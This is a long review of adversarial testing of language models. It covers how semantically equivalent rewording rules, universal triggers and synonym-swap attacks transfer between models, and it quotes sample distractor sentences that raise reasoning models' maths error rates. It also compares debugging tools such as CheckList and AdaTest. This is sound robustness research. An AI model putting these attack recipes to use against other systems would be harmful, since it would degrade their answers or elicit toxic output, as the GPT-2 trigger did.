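An edit that breaks one model may exploit a quirk of that model or a weakness that many models share. The direct test is to apply the edit, unchanged, to a second model. If it causes errors there too, it transfers. Researchers have tested triggers and word replacements this way, and the results vary widely between tasks and models. The evidence that SEARs transfer is weaker and comes from two separate searches that found some of the same rules.

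### Weaknesses shared by two models

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their search separately on BiDAF and on the visual question-answering model. Both published lists include the rule What NOUN→Which NOUN and a rule that contracts "What is" to "What's". The two models have different designs and were trained on different questions, so a shared design or dataset can't explain the overlap.

This observation did not come from a planned test. The published lists contain only rules that did well on each model, so we can't tell from them how many of BiDAF's rules would have failed on the visual model. For instance, the rule that doubles the question mark is missing from the visual list. The extra mark may not have affected the visual model's answers, or the search may never have produced that edit. The overlap is also less surprising because both searches took their candidates from the same paraphrasing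 program, which would tend to produce the same small edits for any question.

Wallace and colleagues describe the paraphrases behind SEARs as "model-agnostic", in contrast to their own triggers. The term fits the search, which can run on any model that returns answers. But the rules found by searching with one model may not work on every other model.

### Triggers on models outside the search

Wallace and colleagues did test whether their triggers work on other models. They chose one-word triggers for natural language inference using two networks, ESIM and DA, then tried them on a version of DA with ELMo embeddings, which they had not used in the search. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the five best triggers for each correct label.

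| Correct label | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

Accuracy fell slightly more for the unseen model than for DA on all three labels. With "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, the unseen model classified only 0.5% of entailment examples correctly. However, it has the same basic design as DA and was trained on the same SNLI examples, so the two models differ in little besides their word vectors.

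The SQuAD triggers transferred much less evenly. Wallace and colleagues built them on BiDAF and tested them on three other models: QANet (a different architecture), a BiDAF with ELMo embeddings, and a BiDAF that also reads words letter by letter. They built a second set on two BiDAF networks at once that differed only in their random initialization. The table gives the share of questions for which each model returned the planted answer, and includes two baselines: the planted answer alone, and the planted answer surrounded by words with a high PMI for the question type.

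| Question type | Text added to the passage | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Answer alone | 0.6% | 3.2% | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| | Trigger (same from one or two networks) | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| | High-PMI words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Who | Answer alone | 13.8% | 14.5% | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| | Trigger from one network | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
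| | Trigger from two networks | 34.4% | 28.9% | 7.3% | 33.5% |
| | High-PMI words | 25.5% | 19.2% | 0.5% | 32.5% |
| When | Answer alone | 28.6% | 19.2% | 26.5% | 7.7% |
| | Trigger from one network | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| | Trigger from two networks | 39.4% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 18.4% |
| | High-PMI words | 29.1% | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.1% |
| Where | Answer alone | 16.9% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
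| | Trigger from one network | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| | Trigger from two networks | 42.9% | 14.4% | 30.7% | 8.4% |
| | High-PMI words | 19.9% | 16.1% | 21.5% | 8.2% |

Some of the apparent transfer comes from the date rather than the trigger words. The "when" trigger from one network succeeded on 20.8% of questions with QANet, but the date alone succeeded on 19.2%. On the ELMo version, the "when" trigger from two networks did slightly worse than the date alone.

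Averaged over the "who", "when" and "where" questions, the answer alone succeeded 19.8% of the time on BiDAF, and triggers built against only that network raised this to 46.3%. On the three unseen models, the same triggers raised the success rate only from 9.5% to 15.2%. Most of the gain was therefore specific to the network the search had attacked.

For these three question types, building the triggers on two networks improved the result in seven of the nine combinations of question type and unseen model. It raised the average to 21.3% but lowered success on the original BiDAF. The two networks had the same design and training data, so the triggers built on one network must have relied partly on chance features of a single training run.

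The high-PMI words, chosen using word counts from the training data and no gradients, averaged 18.0% on the unseen models, more than the triggers made using the gradients of one BiDAF. The comparison somewhat favours the high-PMI words, because Wallace and colleagues made twenty random selections for each question type and kept the one with the best average across all the models, including those treated as unseen. Even so, the word counts were about as good a guide to other models' weaknesses as the gradients were.

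A more accurate model was not always harder to fool. The ELMo version answered 44.5% of the unaltered "why" questions exactly right, compared with 32.3% for BiDAF, yet the "why" trigger, which was built for BiDAF, worked more often on the ELMo version.

Wallace and colleagues increased that success further by deleting words and punctuation from the trigger. Every deletion made the trigger weaker on BiDAF, but the best shortened version raised its success on the ELMo model from 49.7% to 72.9%, or 113 of the 155 "why" questions. The paper's abstract reports this figure as 72%. The researchers chose the deletions by querying the ELMo model itself, so this isn't a pure transfer result. An attacker who could not query the target would have had only the original trigger's 49.7% success rate.

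Wallace and colleagues also tried their GPT-2 trigger on a larger version with 345 million parameters. They judged 58 of 100 continuations to be explicitly racist, compared with 63% for the smaller version, a gap that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. The larger model's text was also more fluent. Both versions are GPT-2, so the result doesn't show how the trigger would affect a model from another developer.

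### Transfer between 63 classifiers

With so few models, it is hard to tell which differences between them matter, so Yuan and colleagues trained 63 text classifiers. Sixty of them combined three types of network with several depths and six kinds of input. The networks were LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs and convolutional networks, which scan short stretches of text for patterns. Four of the inputs treated each word as a unit but used different starting vectors, one used single characters, and one used ELMo, which combines words and characters. The other three models were BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, which split rare words into pieces.

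Each model learned to classify either film reviews by sentiment or AG News items by topic. The researchers attacked 1,000 texts on each model by replacing words with supposed synonyms, using a greedy attack called PWWS and a version of GeneticAttack. They then gave 500 of the successful adversarial examples to every other model and counted how many it misclassified.

Raw transfer rates can mislead because some models are easier to fool than others. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each target model with different random starting values, attacked one copy and tested the attacks on the other. This gives a base rate for how well attacks transfer when only the training run differs. Suppose the base rate is 90% for model A and 60% for model B, and attacks made on model C fool A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time. C's attacks fall 20 points short of A's base rate but only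 10 points short of B's, so by this measure C is more like B, even though its attacks fool A more often.

To isolate each factor, the researchers compared models that differed in only one respect. The table shows how many percentage points the transfer rate was below the base rate.

| What differed | News, PWWS | News, genetic | Reviews, PWWS | Reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation (words, pieces or characters) | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
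| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation, the way a model divides text into units, mattered most and depth least, with the same order in every column. The size of the effect depended on the attack. With the genetic attack, even a change of tokenisation caused a drop of less than five points.

It makes sense that tokenisation matters for attacks that swap whole words. A word-based model looks up one vector for "storage" and another for "depot", and a misleading vector can affect any model that has learned a similar one. A character-based model builds its representation from letters, so it may fail on different words. On AG News under PWWS, examples made on word-based models with random starting vectors fooled other models of that kind 45.7% of the time, but character-based models only 21.4%.

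Examples made on the three BERT-type models also fooled LSTMs more often (35.7% of the time) than examples made on LSTMs fooled the BERT-type models (19.0%). To look for a reason, Yuan and colleagues examined how much each word contributed to a prediction. For a news item that began "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings", most models depended mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", so one replacement could mislead many of them. The BERT-type models used more of the words. They also differ from the other models in architecture, tokenisation and amount of pretraining text, so the comparison can't isolate why they were harder to fool.

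### Choosing models to attack together

An attack that fools several varied models at once should be more likely to fool another. Yuan and colleagues wanted a small group, or ensemble, that would represent the whole pool. They gave each possible group S a score:

f(S) = average over targets t of [ max over s in S of ( min over attacks a of r(s, t, a) ) ]

Here r(s, t, a) is the share of examples made on model s with attack a that fool target t. A group's score on each target therefore comes from the member whose examples transfer best to it, judged by that member's weaker attack. Examples made on the target itself don't count.

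In an invented example with a single attack, three possible members face four targets:

| Source model | Word target 1 | Word target 2 | Character target 1 | Character target 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (words) | 50% | 45% | 20% | 20% | 33.75% |
| B (words) | 45% | 48% | 22% | 20% | 33.75% |
| C (characters) | 25% | 25% | 40% | 38% | 32% |

The group of A and B scores (50 + 48 + 22 + 20)/4 = 35. The group of A and C scores (50 + 45 + 40 + 38)/4 = 43.25, although C has the lowest average on its own. A member's value depends on what it adds to the others, as in the choice of SEARs.

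There are too many possible groups to score them all, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with random groups and favours those with high scores. It makes each new group by merging two good ones and drawing members at random from the merged set, sometimes replacing one with another model from the pool. For the attack, the final group acts as one classifier by averaging its members' outputs.

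The groups of models found this way usually produced more transferable examples than groups of the same size picked by a senior researcher, especially when the groups were small. They also did better than single models and sometimes exceeded the average base rate. Beyond six models, each added model helped less.

### Replacement rules from the ensemble

Yuan and colleagues then used a six-model ensemble to find word replacements that an attacker could apply without querying the target model. Their program tried every permitted synonym for every word in the training texts. For each swap, it added the fall in the ensemble's score for the correct label to the rise in its scores for the other labels. It averaged this sum over all the texts with the same correct label where the swap was possible.

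Suppose "brilliant" becomes "brainy" in a positive review, and the ensemble's positive score falls by 1.8 while its negative score rises by 1.1. These changes add up to 2.9 points. If the total is 0.5 in the only other positive review containing "brilliant", the swap's priority is the average, 1.7. To attack a new positive review, the program makes swaps in order of priority, highest first, until it has changed the permitted share of words.

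Unlike a SEAR, each rule applies only to texts with a particular correct label. For example, someone applying the rule "Replace 'brilliant' with 'brainy' in positive reviews" must first know which reviews are positive.

For comparison, the researchers ranked the same swaps by PMI alone, favouring replacements that were less associated with the correct label and more associated with the other labels. The table shows each method's average success rate across all 63 models and its success rate on BERT.

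| Method | News, all models | News, BERT | Reviews, all models | Reviews, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from the ensemble | 69.0% | 33.0% | 87.7% | 58.3% |
| Rules from PMI alone | 39.6% | 19.7% | 79.0% | 45.1% |
| PWWS, querying each target | 69.1% | 33.2% | 92.0% | 78.5% |
| Genetic attack, querying each target | 82.4% | 65.5% | 95.8% | 92.8% |

On news, the ensemble's rules did as well as PWWS, which averaged 176 queries per text. The rules worked much less well on BERT than on the older networks, but so did PWWS, so part of that gap reflects BERT's general resistance to synonym swaps. On reviews, the rules worked less well on BERT than attacks aimed at it directly.

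These success rates are for the whole collection of rules. The attack could change up to 30% of the words, or twelve in a 40-word news item. A model might still answer correctly after any one replacement and fail only after several. The researchers published no success rates for single rules, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular replacement works on other models. Some replacements also changed the text's meaning, so an answer counted as wrong could be correct.

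The 63 models also included the six in the ensemble, so the main test wasn't entirely on unseen models. Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner test on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, where they repeated the whole procedure and applied the new rules to three models that hadn't been used in it. The attack succeeded on 72.4% of examples for ESIM, 73.8% for DA and 68.4% for XLNet, a large pretrained model. TextFooler, which made about 24 queries per example, did about equally well, at 72.9%, 75.8% and 67.7%. The same limit of 30% applied, so these results are again evidence about a collection of rules.

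### Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

Evidence of transfer between recent language models is mixed. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, found that triggers transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models.

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for ordinary sentences that would make reasoning models fail at mathematics. Reasoning models write long solutions, so searching on them is slow and expensive. The researchers therefore searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, and then tested the sentences they found on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same line.

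In each round, GPT-4o added text to a problem without changing the original wording, V3 tried to solve the altered problem, and another model checked the answer. GPT-4o could revise its addition up to 20 times. V3 had solved 1,618 of the 2,000 original problems, and the search made it fail on 574 of those (35%). R1 got about 114 of the same 574 altered problems wrong (20%).

The researchers then checked R1's failures by hand. Only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. By this count, about 55 of the 114 failures were genuine.

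These additions were written for particular problems. From the successful ones, Rajeev and colleagues selected three sentences that could follow any problem, making them universal triggers in readable English. The team tested these sentences on R1 and a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, using 225 new problems. The table shows the error rate with each sentence as a multiple of the normal error rate.

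| Sentence added | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen model trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments. | 1.7× | 1.94× |
| Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives. | 1.0× | 1.24× |
| Could the answer possibly be around 175? | 2.0× | 1.24× |
| Any of the three | 3.0× | 2.83× |

The paper's title comes from the sentence about cats. According to the abstract, this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in the detailed results it had no effect on R1 and raised the other model's error rate by only about a quarter.

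The combined figures may also overstate the effect. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about 3 problems in 225 to about 10, but the 4.5% counts a problem if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. If the 1.5% is the chance of failing in one attempt, R1 would fail at least once in three independent attempts on 4.4% of problems (1 − 0.985³), even if the sentences had no effect. The real figure would probably be lower, because errors tend to recur on the same hard problems. The results for single sentences are more reliable evidence, and they suggest that two of the three had a modest effect on R1.

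A reader may take the question about 175 as a hint, so it isn't clearly irrelevant. In one geometry problem, R1 originally found the correct length, 61. With the question added, it ran into contradictions and settled on 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it. That answer is wrong, but a student who trusted the person asking might make the same mistake.

The sentences also made some answers longer. With a trigger, 28.0% of R1's responses and 26.4% of those from OpenAI's o1 were more than 1.5 times as long as the originals. Response length varies from run to run, so some of these increases would probably have occurred anyway. Rajeev and colleagues report only lengths for o1 and o3-mini, so their results don't show that the sentences caused errors outside the DeepSeek line.

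In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) tested a broader range of irrelevant sentences, though not these three. They added an average of 2.7 pieces of irrelevant information to each problem in a set of Bangla mathematics problems. Some concerned quantities that belonged to other people, and others described irrelevant properties of an object or plans that nobody carried out. GPT-4.1 and then a native speaker with mathematical training checked that the answers stayed the same.

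All seven models lost accuracy on both sets of problems, by between 3 and 41 percentage points. They came from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) and had 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two models trained for long reasoning lost 14 to 20 points. The weakness recurs across developers, at least in small models. But each addition was tailored to its problem, so the result is evidence for a general recipe for writing additions, like Jia and Liang's, rather than for a fixed sentence that can be reused.

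### The same edit, different failures

Two models can have the same flip rate for a rule but fail on different inputs. If a rule flips 30 of 1,000 correct answers in each model, the two sets of 30 may be identical or may not overlap at all.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured this overlap in eight recent models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3. They compared the models' answers to each question with and without about 10,000 tokens of invented words placed before it. They turned reasoning off or used the lowest available setting. Because a model's answer to the same question can vary between runs, they collected 20 answers with the invented words and 20 without. They then subtracted an estimate of the change that chance alone would produce.

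On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the added text lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 2.1 points. But on the 10% of questions where the text did the most harm, the model's chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 26.2 points. For Mistral Large 3, the corresponding drops were 3.6 and 47.3 points. Gains on other questions offset part of these losses. GPT-4.1 lost an average of 19.7 points on its worst 10% of questions, but gains on other questions offset all its losses, so its overall accuracy did not change.

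The affected questions differed from model to model. The average correlation between two models' changes across the questions was 0.00. For any two models, the lists of the most damaged tenth of questions overlapped slightly more than expected by chance. Two lists of 50 questions would share about 8, rather than 5. Random variation in the answers would have pushed the correlations towards zero, so weak agreement could have gone unnoticed, but strong agreement is unlikely.

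Zhang and colleagues also had other models judge which questions were ambiguous, but these judgments did not predict which answers changed. A model's own uncertainty was a better predictor, as answers tended to change more on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without the added text. This uncertainty did not predict whether the answers would get better or worse.

The invented words were random rather than found by a search, so a trigger built to cause one particular error might produce more agreement between models' errors. The finding is still compatible with Thakur and colleagues' result that the same kinds of rewording tend to be the most harmful in different models, because the same edit can cause errors on different questions in each model. A rule found on another model may therefore be worth testing, but a list of the questions it broke there would be of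 little use to a developer.

### Does shared training data explain recurrence?

The older transfer tests show that the same rules can work on models of different designs, but not whether they work on models trained on different data. ESIM, DA and the ELMo version of DA all trained on SNLI, the reading comprehension models all trained on SQuAD, and Yuan's 63 classifiers used the same standard training set for each task. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the search for triggers that work across datasets to later research.

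Shared training data explains part of the transfer. Yuan and colleagues derived their PMI rules only from counts of words and labels, yet the rules often succeeded. Except where the swaps changed the correct label, that success must come from patterns in the training texts that many of the models had learned. The ensemble's rules did much better on news, which suggests that the networks also shared weaknesses that simple word counts don't capture.

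However, an attack does not always transfer between models trained on the same data. On AG News, PWWS examples made on one model fooled other models in the same architecture class only 40% to 45% of the time, although all had trained on the same texts. These models could still differ in tokenisation, word vectors and depth. The two BiDAF networks were more alike, but the triggers built on one still depended partly on accidents of its training. The data may create a weakness that many models share, but the exact words a search finds work best on the model it was run on.

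The "Which" rule is the best evidence from 2018 that a rule can recur across datasets. A shared gap in the training data could still explain this, because "which" questions were absent from the visual model's training set and may have been rare in BiDAF's. The DeepSeek results don't show which explanation is right either, because R1 comes from the same line as V3, and the Qwen model learned from R1.

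A better test would vary model design and training data separately, as Szegedy and colleagues tried to do with images. Researchers would need a second inference dataset in which "nobody" is equally common under every label. Two halves of SNLI wouldn't be enough, because the same workers' habits would make "nobody" a sign of contradiction in both. Researchers could train ESIM and DA on each dataset and apply the trigger to all four models. If it worked only on the models trained on SNLI, the data would be responsible. If it worked on all four, the models might be treating the word as a clumsy denial.

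### Rerunning the 2018 rules

The recent paraphrase studies don't show whether the published SEARs still work. Lunardi, Faghih, Kostić, Thakur and their colleagues all used language models to reword questions, and none retested the 2018 rules. Their results show that wording still matters, but a model could be sensitive to a new paraphrase and unaffected by the spelling "colour".

If the rules for "which" and "colour" worked because of gaps in the training questions, they should have little effect on a current model that has read large amounts of British and American text. Nobody has offered a comparable explanation for the doubled question mark, so it is unclear whether that rule would still work. Trivial edits can still do harm, as extra white space did in the tests by Thakur and colleagues.

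A rerun would take little effort, since the rules are short and anyone can apply them with a search-and-replace program. It would need more care than in 2018, because current models often vary their answers at random. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, then gets 30 of them wrong when asked again. A rule with a true flip rate of 2% would add only about 20 more errors, which a single run could easily miss or exaggerate. To correct for this, researchers could use Zhang and colleagues' method of collecting many answers to both wordings of each question and subtracting the change that occurs without any edit.

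## Did the rules help people find and fix errors?

Ribeiro and colleagues intended SEARs as a debugging tool, so they compared what people found with and without the search, first on single inputs and then with rules. They also retrained the models to see whether the errors would go away.

### People and the search on single inputs

The first study used 100 visual questions and 100 review sentences that the models had answered correctly. For each one, three online workers each had ten attempts to change the model's answer by rewording the input without changing its meaning. They saw immediately whether each attempt worked, then chose the successful rewording closest to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues compared each worker's choice with the top-scoring result of the SEA search, which gave 300 comparisons per task. Other workers judged whether the rewordings kept the meaning.

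| Who found an acceptable adversary | Visual questions | Review sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Both the worker and the search | 54 (18%) | 31 (10%) |
| Only the worker | 47 (16%) | 45 (15%) |
| Only the search | 54 (18%) | 47 (16%) |
| Neither | 145 (48%) | 177 (59%) |

The workers succeeded in 34% of the comparisons for visual questions and 25% for reviews, while the search succeeded in 36% and 26%. But they mostly succeeded on different inputs. When at least one of them succeeded, both did only about a third of the time for visual questions and a quarter for reviews. Their successes still overlapped somewhat more than they would have if they were unrelated, so some inputs were probably easier for both.

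Workers could also use information that the search lacked. One worker looked at the picture and changed "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?" But the search found tiny changes that the workers missed.

Combining the search with human judgment worked best. When workers chose among the search's five top-scoring adversaries, the success rates were 45% and 33%. But these comparisons are with one worker at a time, and the three workers together would have fooled the model on more inputs than any one of them.

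### Experts writing their own rules

In the second study, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 experts to write their own rules before judging the SEARs. The experts were to submit no more than ten rules that kept the meaning of the inputs and caused as many errors as possible. They could alter validation examples and see the model's predictions. When they entered a search-and-replace rule, the interface counted the errors it caused and listed the inputs it changed, so they could check whether the meaning stayed the same.

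They then judged the 20 SEARs for each task. If an expert accepted more than ten, only the first ten counted.

| Average per expert | Visual questions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions flipped by the expert's own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct predictions flipped by accepted SEARs | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Correct predictions flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
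| Minutes spent judging SEARs | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The accepted SEARs flipped more than four times as many predictions as the experts' rules for visual questions, and more than three times as many for sentiment. But adding the experts' rules to the SEARs raised the share of flipped predictions by 1.5 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively, so the SEARs had missed about half of the predictions that the experts' rules flipped.

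The conditions favoured the algorithm. Ribeiro and colleagues told the experts that they could finish each task in about 15 minutes. The program had already searched for paraphrases across the whole reference set, and the times in the table don't include that search. The comparison fairly measures how much human time the method saves, but it doesn't show what an expert could find in a day.

The rule language was also new to the experts. Only 50% of them tried part-of-speech tags for visual questions, and 36% for sentiment. The rule What NOUN→Which NOUN requires these tags. Without them, an expert who noticed that the model failed on this edit would have had to write a separate rule for each noun, or use What→Which and change the meaning of many questions.

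The experts' goal suited the algorithm, which selects rules to maximise almost the same quantity. A developer might care more about a rule that breaks a few medical questions than one that breaks many questions about the colour of a tray, but experts in this study had no reason to submit the rarer, more serious error. The results show that people can cover many more errors by vetting a program's proposals than by coming up with their own, but not that the program finds the errors that matter most.

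### Tests that people design

Two years later, the first author of the SEAR paper helped to develop a method that leaves the choice of what to test to people. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, which guides the user through a table. The rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers, such as "The food is not poor."
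- An invariance test makes an edit that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should affect the prediction in a known way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

An accepted SEAR could serve as an invariance test. The other two types of test can find errors that a SEAR can't express. For example, commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." When the researchers added negative phrases to tweets, Google's model rated 34.6% of them as noticeably more positive.

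To see whether CheckList helps people, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues gave 18 participants with experience in language processing two hours to test a BERT model. The model had been trained to decide whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates. One group received no guidance, the second a list of capabilities, and the third the list and templates for producing many test cases at once. All three groups wrote only minimum functionality tests. The table gives averages per person.

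| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs that the participant considered worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the list. The templates multiplied the number of cases but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could easily be chance with six people in each group. People seem to have needed ideas about where to look more than a faster way to write examples. However, the list pointed them to areas where this BERT model was weak, since the same paper reports failures under almost every heading on it.

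The researchers also spent about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment model. The team proposed roughly 30 tests and had time to run about 20. They found many previously unknown bugs in a product they had already tested extensively, including in areas, such as negation, for which they had their own benchmarks. This session had no comparison group, and the researchers helped program the tests.

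### Tests that a language model proposes

CheckList still depends on people to think of good examples. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduces AdaTest, a tool that uses a language model (GPT-3 in the paper's experiments) to do most of this work. The user starts with a few tests on a topic, and GPT-3 writes many similar ones. AdaTest runs them on the model under test and shows the user those that fail or come closest to failing. The user keeps the valid ones, which GPT-3 uses as examples in the next round.

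Each round can move closer to a failure. One user began with "This is not good", which a sentiment model gave a probability of 0 of being positive. Later suggestions included "I didn't think the pizza was any good" (0.28) and finally "I didn't think the eggs were very good" (0.94).

Ten people with a background in machine learning tried both AdaTest and CheckList on Microsoft's sentiment model and on GPT-2, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Some of these failures were in areas where the published CheckList tests had found few errors or none. For instance, the sentiment model correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive, but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral.

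Another 24 people, with no technical background, looked for harmless political statements that a content-moderation model would label toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a page that showed the model's output as they typed. They always used that page first, so practice may have helped them with AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most.

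Failures per minute can overstate how many different weaknesses this kind of tool finds. Once a user has found one failing sentence, GPT-3 generates similar ones, and several of them may expose the same weakness. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed near-duplicates, but "I didn't think the food was that good" and a similar sentence about eggs could still count as two failures. The SEAR algorithm also counts inputs, but it favours rules that make the model fail on different inputs.

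None of these studies gave SEARs to one group and CheckList or AdaTest to another, so they don't show which method would help a developer most.

### What counts as an unexpected error?

A search is most useful when it finds errors that nobody would have thought to look for. The SEAR algorithm did this with the doubled question mark. But it could find only rewordings that a translation program scored as likely and that fit into a single search-and-replace rule, so the kind of error was fixed in advance and only the details could be surprising.

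Ribeiro and Lundberg criticize SEARs for detecting only inconsistent answers to paraphrases. A model that ignores a real change in meaning would look stable. The BERT model in the CheckList study treated questions such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" as duplicates in 98% of test pairs. A search for edits that keep the meaning would not report this as an error.

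Other searches have different limits. A trigger search finds only strings that work on many inputs. CheckList finds only errors that its users think to test for, though they can go beyond its suggested headings. The Microsoft team did so with sentences such as "There was no AC", which is a complaint only because customers expect air conditioning. AdaTest accepts any text, but GPT-3 bases its suggestions on existing tests, and the user decides which topics to pursue.

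A more useful test may be whether a method finds errors that competent people missed with other methods. By this standard, SEARs did well in the expert study, but so did the experts, whose rules broke some inputs that the SEARs had not. In practice, a team at a software company had used CheckList and GPT-3 to improve a model that spots tasks in emails. In an hour with AdaTest, two members of the team found many new bugs, including some that the team thought it had fixed.

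### Retraining on the same edits

Ribeiro and colleagues tried to fix the errors by retraining each model on its original training examples plus versions edited by the rules. They used only the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted, four for visual questions and 16 for sentiment. They then applied the same rules to validation inputs that the model had answered correctly and counted the errors.

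Similarly, Iyyer and colleagues paraphrased the training sets of SST and SICK, retrained the classifiers, and measured how many held-out examples at least one paraphrase could still break.

| Edits used for training and testing | Task | Edited inputs that failed, before | Edited inputs that failed, after | Ordinary error rate, before | Ordinary error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEARs | Visual questions | 12.6% | 1.4% | 44.4% | 45.7% |
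| SEARs | Sentiment | 12.6% | 3.4% | 22.1% | 21.3% |
| SCPN | SST (sentiment) | 41.8% | 31.4% | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| SCPN | SICK (inference) | 33.8% | 19.8% | 17.9% | 17.3% |
| Back-translation | SST (sentiment) | 20.2% | 20.0% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| Back-translation | SICK (inference) | 20.4% | 11.2% | 17.9% | 18.0% |

Training on SEARs removed most of the errors those rules had caused, and the small changes in ordinary error were within the range that retraining alone produces. Training on SCPN's paraphrases helped less. A SEAR makes the same edit in training and testing, while SCPN writes a new sentence each time and gives the model up to ten chances to fail. Some of SCPN's paraphrases had also lost their original label, so correct predictions on those would count as errors.

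Back-translation, which mostly swaps words, gave almost no protection on SST. Iyyer and colleagues attribute this to its lack of variety in sentence structure.

All of these tests reused the edits from training. A model that has seen "colour" in thousands of questions should treat it like "color", but it could still fail on "grey". Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge that they showed robustness only to the templates they used. Neither group reported a new search against the retrained models, which might have found other edits that made them fail.

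### Repairs that cause new errors

Ribeiro and Lundberg found that a repair can introduce a new error. A sentiment model had labelled neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", as negative. After training on corrected examples, it often labelled strong opinions on immigration, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", as neutral. It had apparently learned to label any statement about immigration as neutral.

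They therefore ran AdaTest again after each repair and added the new errors to the training examples. They repeated this until failures became hard to find, which took an average of about three rounds per topic for duplicate questions and four for sentiment. For comparison, they trained the same models on examples from CheckList templates.

The difference was greatest on PAWS, a separate set of sentence pairs that share most of their words. The duplicate-question model was 44.4% accurate on PAWS before the repairs. Accuracy fell to 32.9% after training on CheckList examples from six topics, but rose to 53.8% after training on the AdaTest examples instead. On the ordinary validation set, the two repaired models were 91.0% and 91.1% accurate, compared with 91.9% for the original.

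A check of ordinary accuracy would have missed the damage. Ribeiro and colleagues used only ordinary accuracy to look for side effects, so their SEAR results don't rule out similar damage.

### Protection against unseen edits

Jia and Liang found in 2017 that a retrained BiDAF model failed again when the distracting sentence was moved to the start of the passage. Min and colleagues cite several studies, including those on SEARs and SCPN, as evidence that training on one kind of example often fails to help with others. The SEARs and SCPN studies don't show this, because they didn't test other kinds of edits.

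Their own experiment, in which they trained BERT on sentences with the subject and object swapped, was more encouraging. Accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on misleading HANS pairs with a prepositional phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". It rose from 33% to 83% on misleading pairs with a relative clause.

Training on passive sentences helped far less overall than training on swapped subjects and objects, and it left accuracy on HANS's own passive pairs lower, at 1% rather than 13%. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT used the word "by" in the passive examples as a cue and took word order into account only when "by" was present. The most effective training also made BERT less accurate on pairs where relying on word overlap gives the right answer.

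Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, asked whether automatic attacks prepare a model for human ones. They trained a large BERT model on the first of ANLI's three successive rounds of human attacks, then added different kinds of machine-made examples. Two sets came from TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace words. For two others, a language model learned to imitate the first-round human attacks, and the table shows whichever of these two methods did better on the first two rounds. The figures are accuracy on human-written examples, where guessing would score about 33%.

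| Machine-made examples added | Round 1 | Round 2 (unseen) | Round 3 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Imitated human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

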